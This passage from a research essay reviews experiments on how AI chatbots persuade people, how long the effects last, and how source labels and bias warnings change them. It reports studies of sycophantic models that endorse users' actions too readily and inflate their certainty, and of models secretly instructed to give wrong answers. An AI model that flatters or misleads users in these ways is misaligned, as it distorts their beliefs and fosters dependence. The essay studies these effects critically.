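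The follow-up has other limitations. The researchers did not preregister it, although they analysed it with the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments. The people who responded may differ from those who did not. Some participants had discussed the same policy in more than one experiment, so a later conversation could have reinforced or reversed the effect of the first.

The effect on behaviour did not measurably last. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 6 pence, and an AI that explained what donations achieve increased it by about 17 pence. The researchers gave participants another £1 at the follow-up, typically four and a half months later, and could no longer detect an effect. This result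 does not support the idea that the AI worked by the central route, which should influence behaviour for longer. But people who had already donated may have felt that they had done their share.

The 15% figure is still higher than the earlier one-month results would suggest. In those experiments, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the remaining effect had kept shrinking by 60% each month, only about 1% would have been left after five months. The experiments used different models and policies, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests the loss slows down. One possible reason is that a minority of people thought the arguments through and kept their new opinion, while most people's opinions soon drifted back. However, ordinary forgetting also tends to slow over time, even when everyone has thought equally hard about a subject.

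Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to inattentive answers or to participants telling researchers what they want to hear. This makes it more likely that some participants really changed their minds, whether through the central or the peripheral route.

### Three explanations for the power of many claims

The average number of factual claims in a group's conversations explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade better, which have different implications for how long the effect should last.

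The simplest explanation is that each claim gives people a little more reason to agree. This fits the central route if people consider the claims as they read them. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, including the time participants spent writing their own messages. They could have considered some carefully, but probably not all.

Another possibility is that people have different concerns, and a longer list is more likely to include something that matters to a particular person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each claim independently has a 5% chance of being the one that would persuade someone. The chance that a conversation with *n* claims includes at least one such claim is

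1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23% for 5 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. This explanation is the easiest to reconcile with lasting change. A person could ignore 36 claims and think hard about the one on, say, how a higher pension age would affect people in their own job. They would also need to remember only that claim, so competition between similar memories would matter less.

The last explanation is that people treat the number of claims as a cue, as students with little at stake did in the 1984 experiment where they read three or nine arguments. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* likewise suggests that both humans and language models may use length as a general way to persuade.

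An experiment by Wood and colleagues suggests that people who know little about a topic may be more easily persuaded by longer arguments. They gave 120 students three arguments against protecting the environment, in either a short version or one about twice as long with essentially the same information. Students who could list few facts or experiences related to the environment agreed more with the long version, by about 1.5 points on a 15-point scale. For students who could list many, length made a difference of only about 0.1 points, but strong arguments worked better than weak ones. The long version also made the speaker seem slightly more expert. These results are only suggestive, because the test of whether length mattered more to the less informed students was not clearly significant.

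The AI's advantage over humans was also larger among people who knew less about the policy (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). The quantity of facts may have impressed them more, but the result fits equally well with the idea that claims add up, since more of the facts would have been new to them.

If people were persuaded by the number of claims, the elaboration likelihood model implies that the effect should fade quickly, because a few months later they would have no reasons of their own for rebuilding the opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to examine its claims. By this reasoning, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but the researchers did not observe this.

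This is weak evidence against the model because the retention figures are so uncertain. The difference between the groups is a better test. If the first 7.3 points of the AI's effect had faded exactly as the humans' effect did, and the extra 5.6 points had come from a cue and vanished completely, the two groups would have held the same opinions on average after ten months. They still differed by 1.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero, which suggests that some of the extra change lasted.

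Even so, a cue could have produced part of the 5.6 points, since cues can leave some lasting change, as Chaiken's experiment showed over ten days. The postulate about durability also concerns equal changes in attitude, whereas the AI changed attitudes much more than the humans did. A follow-up after one or two weeks would have been more informative, because the effects would still have been large enough to show whether they faded at different rates.

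### Why a false claim is not a weak argument

Participants seem to have barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. In the earlier comparison of eight strategies, by contrast, additional inaccurate claims hardly increased persuasion. Neither study randomly varied accuracy. The fact-checking was also automated, and any mistakes in sorting true claims from false ones would make accuracy seem to matter less than it did.

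Accuracy differs from argument quality, so this result doesn't show that participants weren't thinking. An argument quality test would indicate little elaboration if strong and weak arguments worked equally well, but strong arguments need not be accurate. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* defines an argument as any information that bears on a person's own judgement of a proposal's merits, whether or not it is true. Some invented claims that an assistant might make to the student who asked about depression illustrate the difference.

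| | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| "Most students who used the counselling service felt better within two months." | Strong and accurate | Strong and inaccurate |
| "The counselling service has new chairs in its waiting room." | Weak and accurate | Weak and inaccurate |

Careful thought protects people from irrelevant claims much better than from false ones. A student who thinks carefully will be more impressed by the claim about recovery than by the one about chairs, but cannot tell whether either is true without access to the service's records.

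Requiring accuracy can still limit which strong arguments are available, because a good case for a false conclusion usually requires some false evidence. This may be why GPT-4o was so much worse at promoting conspiracy theories in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) when it was told to use only accurate information, even if readers could not detect falsehoods. Policies such as the pension age have accurate arguments on both sides, so the same instruction would weaken a persuader much less.

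People may also miss flaws they could find without outside knowledge. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) describes an experiment in which 60 Dutch students read about a proposed final exam. All the texts described the same benefits, but some gave poorer support for them. One text, for example, attributed a 34% rise in grades to the exam but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The texts with flawed support were no less persuasive, even among students who might have to take the exam, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts students wrote down mentioned a flaw.

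With just 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. The written thoughts are more striking, because the students had all the information they needed to spot the problem with the grades. They may have read carelessly, or they may have thought mainly about whether they wanted the exam. The second explanation fits Hustinx and colleagues' finding that texts are more persuasive when their arguments make a policy's effects seem more desirable. If it is right, people can elaborate on a claim by considering how it would affect them, without asking whether the evidence supports it.

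The psychologist Tom Stafford is more optimistic about the AI's success. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes his argument that if facts persuade people, "that is good news for human reasonableness". It would be good news if people were weighing the facts, and the AI did worse when it was slowed down, which suggests that information mattered more than charm. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, reasonable readers can still end up with false beliefs.

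### Humans who told stories or listened

Although the AI succeeded, the experiments did not test whether information persuades better than emotion or has longer-lasting effects, because the human persuaders could use whatever approach they liked. The debaters, for instance, had trained for years to argue from evidence and had researched the policies beforehand.

Human persuaders relied mainly on a personal approach, either telling stories or listening, in 71% of their conversations, and these were clearly less persuasive than the AI's. If they had matched the AI's 12.9 points, the other 29% would have had to move people more than 6 points in the wrong direction for the human average to be 7.3. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories or questions when they had run out of facts or when the other person seemed unreceptive, so the result doesn't show how well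 the same people would have done with a different approach.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a separate experiment in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. That is a reason to doubt that listening explains the lasting effects of the doorstep conversations about immigration, in which canvassers combined listening with stories.

Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to, and better at stirring emotion than the canvassers, although its instructions covered only the results that donations achieve. The AI may therefore have been more persuasive in both the information it gave and its emotional appeal, and both could have contributed to its small remaining effect on political attitudes.

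The human persuaders were also strangers who could communicate only by text. Face to face, they could have used their voice and facial expressions, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. A friend or a doctor also has the advantage of being trusted already, and a stranger has little chance to earn that trust in 14 minutes of typing.

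## Trust, warmth and flattery over repeated conversations

The debaters and canvassers had one text conversation to win a stranger's trust, whereas an assistant that someone consults every week has much longer. If familiarity makes people trust the assistant, they may accept its conclusions without examining its reasons. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that beliefs changed this way will fade unless further conversations renew them or the trust also affects how people think about the arguments.

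### Four weekly conversations in Italy

In spring 2025, a team led from the University of Trento asked Italian adults to discuss one subject with the same language model once a week for four weeks (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). The subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and the model was one of four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Participants began with at least 50 words of their own. A hidden instruction told the model to point out fallacies in what they wrote, and cards on the screen suggested ways to challenge the model in return. After ten exchanges, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

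Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed answers from the 770 people who finished all four weeks with usable data. Conviction stayed largely stable, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Reported opinion change varied more, and its strongest predictor was how much people trusted language models, as measured by a questionnaire they filled in before each conversation.

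The study's design doesn't fully support the title's claim about susceptible people, because every participant talked to a model. Suppose average conviction was 80 points in all four weeks. The conversations had no effect if people who only wrote down their views each week would also have stayed at 80. But if repeating their case would have raised them to 90, the conversations lowered conviction by 10 points. Only a comparison group that didn't use AI could show which is right. The researchers also measured conviction only after each conversation, so they would have missed a large drop during the first one.

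The wording of the question could also hide a change of opinion. Someone who changed their mind in the first week could open the second conversation with new arguments and be fully convinced of those, so their conviction would look stable.

The link with trust also has more than one possible explanation. Trusting people may have accepted the model's claims, which would be persuasion by the peripheral route. But agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, and some participants may give generous ratings to everything. Carrillo and colleagues treat the answers about opinion change as reports of feeling influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change.

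### Why keen thinkers reported more change

People higher in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, reported more opinion change too. The full elaboration likelihood model can explain this if the assistants argued well, because good arguments should persuade people more when they think carefully about them. The result fits poorly with a simple reading of the model, in which people who enjoy thinking resist a chatbot's arguments and trusting people accept them.

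The assistants may not have argued well. An automated classifier found fallacies in 14.5% of their messages, close to the 17% it found in the participants' messages. The classifier may have made many mistakes, particularly because it worked on translations from Italian. Keen thinkers may also have been better at noticing that they had changed their minds, or more willing to admit it.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that trust should matter less to people who examine the arguments for themselves. Carrillo and colleagues' main statistical model treats trust and need for cognition as separate influences, so it cannot show whether trust has less effect on people with a high need for cognition.

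The project's public data might still give some evidence of how long changes in belief last. Participants ended each session by writing at least 50 words about what they now thought, and began the next with another 50. Comparing the two texts would give a rough idea of how much of a change lasted the week. But some of the texts may be unusable. One sample answer that Carrillo and colleagues print is an encyclopedia-style list of the causes of climate change, from which we can learn little about its writer's opinion.

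### Approval, warmth and facts

None of the Italian participants got a deliberately friendlier or more agreeable model than the others, so the project can't show how an assistant's manner affects beliefs. Experiments on sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, come closer to showing this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot if films are getting longer, or instead asking if they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question.

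Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 Americans to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, participants whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about 1.0 points higher on being in the right and about 0.5 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it.

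Disapproval could have caused part of these differences, since no group talked to a neutral model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering model blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were just as able to take that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking are not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that flattery alone may have a smaller effect than Cheng and colleagues' figures indicate.

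Approval also seems to matter more than warmth. In an experiment with written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply endorsed the person's behaviour and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the experiment described in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and how closely it fitted its answers to the context. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving a decision to rejecting it. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted who relied on it.

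Replies that take the user's side also tend to give reasons for doing so, though. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of approval from the effect of those reasons. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, explains that some chatbots in the third experiment supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

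This is the clearest evidence that the informational part of an agreeable answer affects beliefs more than the emotional part, at least immediately. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood can entrench a belief whatever the content. But that paper is about delusions, and people at risk of delusions may respond differently from people discussing gun control.

An agreeable assistant can even weaken a person's initial preference. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and favoured considerations that supported their initial preferences, yet on average its advice moved them away from those preferences. One possible reason is that people already knew the case for their own preference, so only the few opposing considerations were new. Rathje and colleagues instructed their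 agreeable chatbots to affirm the participant's view, which probably left less room for opposing considerations.

### How agreement could produce a lasting belief

If validation only makes a conversation pleasant, the elaboration likelihood model implies that any direct effect on beliefs will be brief. But a social cue can also bias elaboration, making people's thoughts about a subject more favourable to one side.

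Suppose the student who asked about depression had added that counselling probably wouldn't help. An agreeable assistant might say the doubt is understandable and mention long waiting lists. Reassured, the student thinks of a friend who gave up after two sessions, then of how hard it would be to talk to a stranger. The assistant agrees with each point and adds to it. The student never asks whether the friend's experience was typical, and leaves with several well-rehearsed reasons not to try counselling.

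By Petty and Cacioppo's reasoning, this attitude should last even if the thinking behind it was biased, because durability depends on how much people think. A social appeal could therefore prompt thinking that produces an attitude as durable as one based on statistics. Comparing "emotional" with "informational" messages would hide this.

Some of the results fit the elaboration likelihood model. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, so users have little reason to look for objections when an assistant agrees with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and in one experiment the effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective.

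But nobody recorded what participants were thinking. They may have weighed the information fairly and reached a one-sided conclusion because the information was one-sided. To test this, researchers could have an assistant agree or disagree with each person's opening statement, then give everyone the same balanced facts and ask them to list their thoughts. If agreement biases elaboration, people whose assistant agreed should list more thoughts in favour of their original view than people whose assistant disagreed. The two groups should list similar thoughts if only the facts affect their thinking.

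Flattery usually strengthens an attitude that someone already holds, so a follow-up would have to measure how much of the increase lasts. If the conversation had raised the student's doubt about counselling from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, a score of 60 a month later would count as no retention, even though the student still doubted counselling.

### Three weeks of flattery and five days of advice

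Biased elaboration could build up over many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these flattery experiments, with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some participants had 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, in which they discussed personal problems, choosing from topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The other participants didn't talk to an AI.

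Users of the flattering model felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the model kept no record of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral model (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

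Among users of the flattering model, certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. It was no higher than among users of the neutral model, though it was higher than among users of the challenging one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that flattery steadily entrenches beliefs, because participants could discuss a different problem each time, such as a friendship in one session and sleep in the next, and so might not have been rehearsing the same belief. The group without AI can't serve as a comparison, because the researchers measured certainty after each session and that group completed only the first and last surveys.

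The relationship with the assistant did grow, and it also grew when the assistant was not designed to flatter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another to a summary of a questionnaire about the person, and a third to neither. With all three, people felt closer to the model each day, considered it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness and perceived competence each rose by about 0.15 points a session, and personalisation made no detectable difference to either trend.

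At first, personalisation made people less willing to take advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone already may feel intrusive. The model with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, however, so they think differences in its instructions may explain its result. Users of the personalised versions were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions for using a household object, but those whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. This hints at greater influence without a loss of judgement, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

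People who rate an assistant as more competent with each day may examine its arguments less. The higher ratings could also be a fair response to good advice. Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, and they analysed only people who completed all five sessions, which excludes anyone who quit because the advice was poor.

People do not necessarily learn from experience how much to rely on an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with assistants that differed in accuracy. When participants learned after each conversation whether the assistant had been right, they came to rely differently on accurate and inaccurate assistants. Without that feedback, their reliance showed no systematic change, and the assistants moved participants' confidence by 46, 43 and 45 percentage points regardless of accuracy.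 Users seldom get clear feedback on advice about a friendship or a tax policy, so they may trust an assistant for months without finding out whether it deserves that trust.

### Effects that last and effects that are renewed

The table shows when each team last measured something close to a belief.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and colleagues | Four weekly conversations | Conviction, after the fourth conversation |
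| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or conversation | Feeling in the right, immediately afterwards |
| Rathje and colleagues | One conversation | Political attitude and certainty, immediately afterwards |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Certainty, after the last conversation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily conversations | Opinions of the AI and its advice, after the fifth conversation |

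None of these studies measured beliefs after contact had ended. Fang and colleagues' four-week randomised trial (2025) doesn't provide this evidence either, because it studied the psychosocial effects of using chatbots rather than persuasion. So there is no figure for how long the effects of an assistant's warmth or flattery last, and no basis for saying that they fade faster than the effects of its facts.

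The longer experiments don't establish that social effects last. People still felt close to the assistant after three weeks, but they had talked to it that same day, so the feeling may have lasted on its own or each conversation may have renewed it.

A simple calculation shows how different these are. Suppose each conversation changes a belief by *a* points, and a share *r* of the change is left when the next conversation begins. If the effects add up, the total just after a conversation approaches

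*a* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If each change is 3 points and half of it remains a week later, the total approaches 6 points. The table compares this with a single argument that changes a belief by 6 points in the first week and keeps 90% of its effect from each week to the next.

| Invented example | After the first conversation | After the tenth weekly conversation | Four weeks after contact ends |
|---|---|---|---|
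| One durable argument, in the first conversation only | 6.0 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Flattery in every conversation | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 0.4 points |

After ten weeks of conversations, the flattery has the larger effect, although its individual effects fade much faster. Four weeks after the conversations stop, the argument has the larger effect. The calculation probably overestimates the cumulative effect of flattery, because people may get used to compliments.

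The elaboration likelihood model addresses lasting effects and allows for repeated cues, but it does not explain who will come back for more of them. Flattery may matter most there. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI model that endorsed them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. An assistant that people enjoy has more chances to influence them, including through the facts it gives. However, these studies measured choices and intentions within an experiment, and people may behave differently with the assistants they use at home.

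Measuring beliefs just before and just after each conversation would give a first estimate of how much of a change lasts until the next one. The Italian project could have made three such estimates, each covering a week, by also asking its question about opinions at the start of each session. In a stronger test, people would use either a flattering or a neutral assistant for several weeks, and then a randomly chosen half of each group would stop. If, a month later, the difference in beliefs between the flattering and neutral groups had mostly disappeared among people who stopped but remained among those who continued, the effect would depend on continued conversations. If the difference remained in both halves, and people had listed many one-sided thoughts during the conversations, biased elaboration would be a good explanation.

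## Experiments that change who or what the speaker is said to be

Users' ideas about what an AI is could affect how closely they examine its answers. The elaboration likelihood model can account for this because it treats the source of a message as a variable that can serve as a cue or an argument, or change how people think. But researchers varied the traits of human sources, such as expertise, likability, self-interest and effort.

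An AI might differ from human speakers only on variables the model already includes, for example by seeming very expert and entirely disinterested. Researchers would then need to take new measurements but not revise the model. The model would fail if beliefs about AI affected persuasion in a way that fits none of the roles it gives to variables, or if the source, the message and the recipient could no longer be told apart.

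### The same arguments under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The increase was about the same with the AI label as with no label, and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

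Few people have much at stake in these policies, and according to the model, that is when the source should matter most. But both labels described an expert, so readers may have relied on the source and considered the two equally good. The estimate is also imprecise. The AI label could have reduced the effect by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, which is nearly a third of the average effect.

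Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. However, that experiment asked people how persuasive the arguments were, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether arguments changed people's minds.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that each held. They described GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5, with no detectable difference between the labels. Instructing GPT-4o to write more like a person made no detectable difference either.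 In comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took the speaker to be human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result.

A newer experiment did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each of them against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human.

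This gap may be overestimated. The researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, who doubted that they were talking to a human, and so may have kept the most trusting. If those 87 had been included and had not changed their beliefs, the group's average fall would have been about 9 points. The messages in both groups also imitated a person's style, which may have seemed odd coming from an AI.

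Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, and that the source matters more when the subject is health. The second suggestion can fit the elaboration likelihood model. Although the model predicts that people with more at stake rely less on the speaker, it also allows information about the speaker to serve as an argument. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim about vaccines can reasonably ask whether the speaker is neutral, and participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may also have rated the AI as less neutral because it had failed to convince them.

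None of these researchers measured beliefs again later. The experiments show how labels affect the immediate change in belief, but not whether that change lasts longer when the same arguments seem to come from a person.

### A speaker with no obvious motive

A user who asks for advice may see no reason for software to mislead anyone. According to *Just the facts*, participants in the original conspiracy experiments had been told to expect a neutral AI. To find out how much this impression of neutrality matters, researchers have to change it.

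DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to correct the view in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political sympathies of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

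| Warning | Average fall in agreement (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points |
| Biased training data | 0.93 |
| Biased training data and Altman's politics | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the correction by 28%. Participants who read it wrote more in the conversation, and a language model that compared the transcripts judged them to be more argumentative, not more dismissive. This is some of the best evidence that a belief about an AI can bias how people elaborate on its arguments, instead of acting as a simple cue to dismiss them. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the resistance should last because people had rehearsed their objections.

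A third warning, that AI systems can be biased in no particular direction although their developers try to correct it, made hardly any difference. Yet the general warning by Orchinik and Rand cut persuasion by about half. Their wording may explain the difference, because they told people that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", which gives users a reason for suspicion that an accidental flaw does not. The topics also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had the chatbot defend a consensus among economists, while Orchinik and Rand chose contested political questions.

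In one of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotion in conversations about housing. They found no sign that the warning's effect varied with the type of appeal or the topic, although they tested for both at once. If suspicion does weaken factual and emotional appeals equally, its absence doesn't help factual appeals more than emotional ones.

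To account for these results, the elaboration likelihood model needs only a new value for trustworthiness, one of the oldest variables in persuasion research. People who learn that a speaker has a motive to persuade become harder to persuade, whether the speaker is a person or a chatbot. The absence of a motive is a less useful cue with an AI, however. When a person has no stake in a question, that is some evidence that their account is balanced. But an AI's training can slant its account even when nobody intended to persuade, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o's historical summaries, so a user who correctly sees no motive may still get a one-sided answer.

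### Long answers that cost nothing to write

People sometimes treat a large number of arguments as a cue. One reason may be that a person needs knowledge and effort to produce nine arguments, so a long list suggests that the speaker has studied the subject. A language model can write nine arguments as easily as three, for a good position or a bad one. Users who understand this should be less impressed by a long list.

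Whether an AI label makes people less impressed by a large number of arguments depends on why the number impresses them. If they use it to judge the speaker, the label should weaken its effect. If they follow a cruder rule, that a position with more reasons is more likely to be right, the label should make no difference. The experiments with expert human persuaders can't settle this, because the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI.

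A direct test would give readers with little at stake either three or nine weak arguments, and attribute them to either a person or an AI. If the six extra arguments raised agreement by 8 points under the human label but only 2 under the AI label, readers would have treated length as a sign of effort. Gains of 8 points under both labels would favour the cruder rule that more arguments are better. The elaboration likelihood model could accommodate either result, because it doesn't specify how strongly each cue affects agreement. It would be harder to reconcile with the model if nine weak arguments from an AI also impressed people who were examining them carefully.

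### Objective machine or social partner

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people judge technology partly by a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which they assume that whatever a machine produces has machine-like qualities such as objectivity. Ballot and colleagues cite several experiments that fit this idea, including some in which Republican partisans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they thought an AI was responsible.

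Another tradition, Computers as Social Actors, starts from the observation that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers. Carrillo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human-like features made people respond slightly more socially to text-based chatbots. These features affected rapport and trust more than behaviour.

The two ideas lead to different predictions about the same chatbot. Making it more human-like should increase people's social response to it but could weaken their impression that it is a neutral machine. Dehnert and Mongeau (2022), who reviewed both ideas, distinguish messages in which the AI is hardly noticeable from direct conversations with an obvious AI. Such conversations have many machine-like and social features, so it is especially hard to predict which will matter more.

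The newer evidence doesn't clearly favour either idea. Ballot and colleagues found that, among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who thought machines were better than humans at such discussions also considered the chatbot more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). But as a group, participants who knew their partner was an AI considered it less neutral than other participants considered the supposed human. They also felt more pressured and felt a greater threat to their self-image, although the researchers had expected an AI to provoke weaker social reactions than a person. Boissin and colleagues found that neither a human label nor a human-like style made a detectable difference.

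The source label "AI" therefore means different things to different users. One may think of an assistant as a calculator, another as a friend and a third as a product of a company they dislike, and the same user may change their mind after a news story. The elaboration likelihood model can treat any of these views as a cue or as an influence on thinking. But to test such an explanation, researchers would have to measure participants' beliefs about the AI before the conversation, and Ballot and colleagues measured them afterwards.

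### Accepting an answer without checking it

If users consider an AI competent, they may stop examining what it tells them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

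In the first experiment, some participants could ask a version of GPT-4o for help with each of seven puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Participants without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident overall than those without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

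When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how many abandoned their own judgement, because some would have made the same mistake anyway. People without the AI got over half the puzzles wrong. Participants consulted the AI on only about half the puzzles. If they did as well on the rest as people without the AI, they solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which it gave them a wrong answer, compared with 46% for people without it. The people who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with, so the true effect could be smaller.

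Shaw and Nave argue that theories of fast and slow thinking assume all thinking happens in a person's head, and they propose adding AI as a third system. This seems unnecessary for explaining persuasion. People who accept an answer because the source seems competent are taking the peripheral route, as they always could with a doctor or a clever friend. The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that people surrender more readily to an AI than to a person.

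The model also correctly predicts what reduces surrender. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. Motivation probably made them check more, although the feedback also taught them that the AI was unreliable. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those higher in need for cognition solved more of the puzzles it got wrong.

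*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to admit uncertainty, even though the advice was usually wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

The rise in confidence is harder to explain with the model, because Petty and Cacioppo link confidence to the memory of having thought something through. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to regard an AI's reasoning as their own. If so, someone could hold a belief as confidently, and perhaps for as long, as if they had elaborated on it themselves. Shaw and Nave didn't test this, and they studied puzzle answers rather than attitudes. A first test could ask participants a week later for both the answer and the reasoning behind it. Participants who remember the answer and believe they worked it out, but can't give the reasoning, would be difficult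 to account for under the theory.

### When the user helps to write the message

In the classic experiments, everyone in a group received the same speech, so researchers could attribute differences in attitudes to the source, the arguments or how people thought. But a user of an AI assistant chooses the question, asks for more detail on one point and ignores another. The user's thinking therefore affects which arguments the assistant presents next.

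It is difficult to hold the content of a conversation fixed. Gallegos et al. could show everyone the same text, but Boissin et al. and Ballot et al. could keep only the model's instructions the same. When the warning about political bias made people argue more, the chatbot presumably answered their objections, so the measured effect of the warning would include the effect of those answers.

Letting users ask questions also complicates the argument quality test, because researchers can decide which arguments an assistant begins with but not which ones the questions will bring out. A person who thinks hard may ask better questions and so receive stronger arguments. That person's belief might then last because of how they processed the arguments or because the arguments were better.

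Choosing the question could make elaboration more likely, since people usually ask about things they want to know. It could also make that elaboration more one-sided, for example if the student had asked only why counselling often fails.

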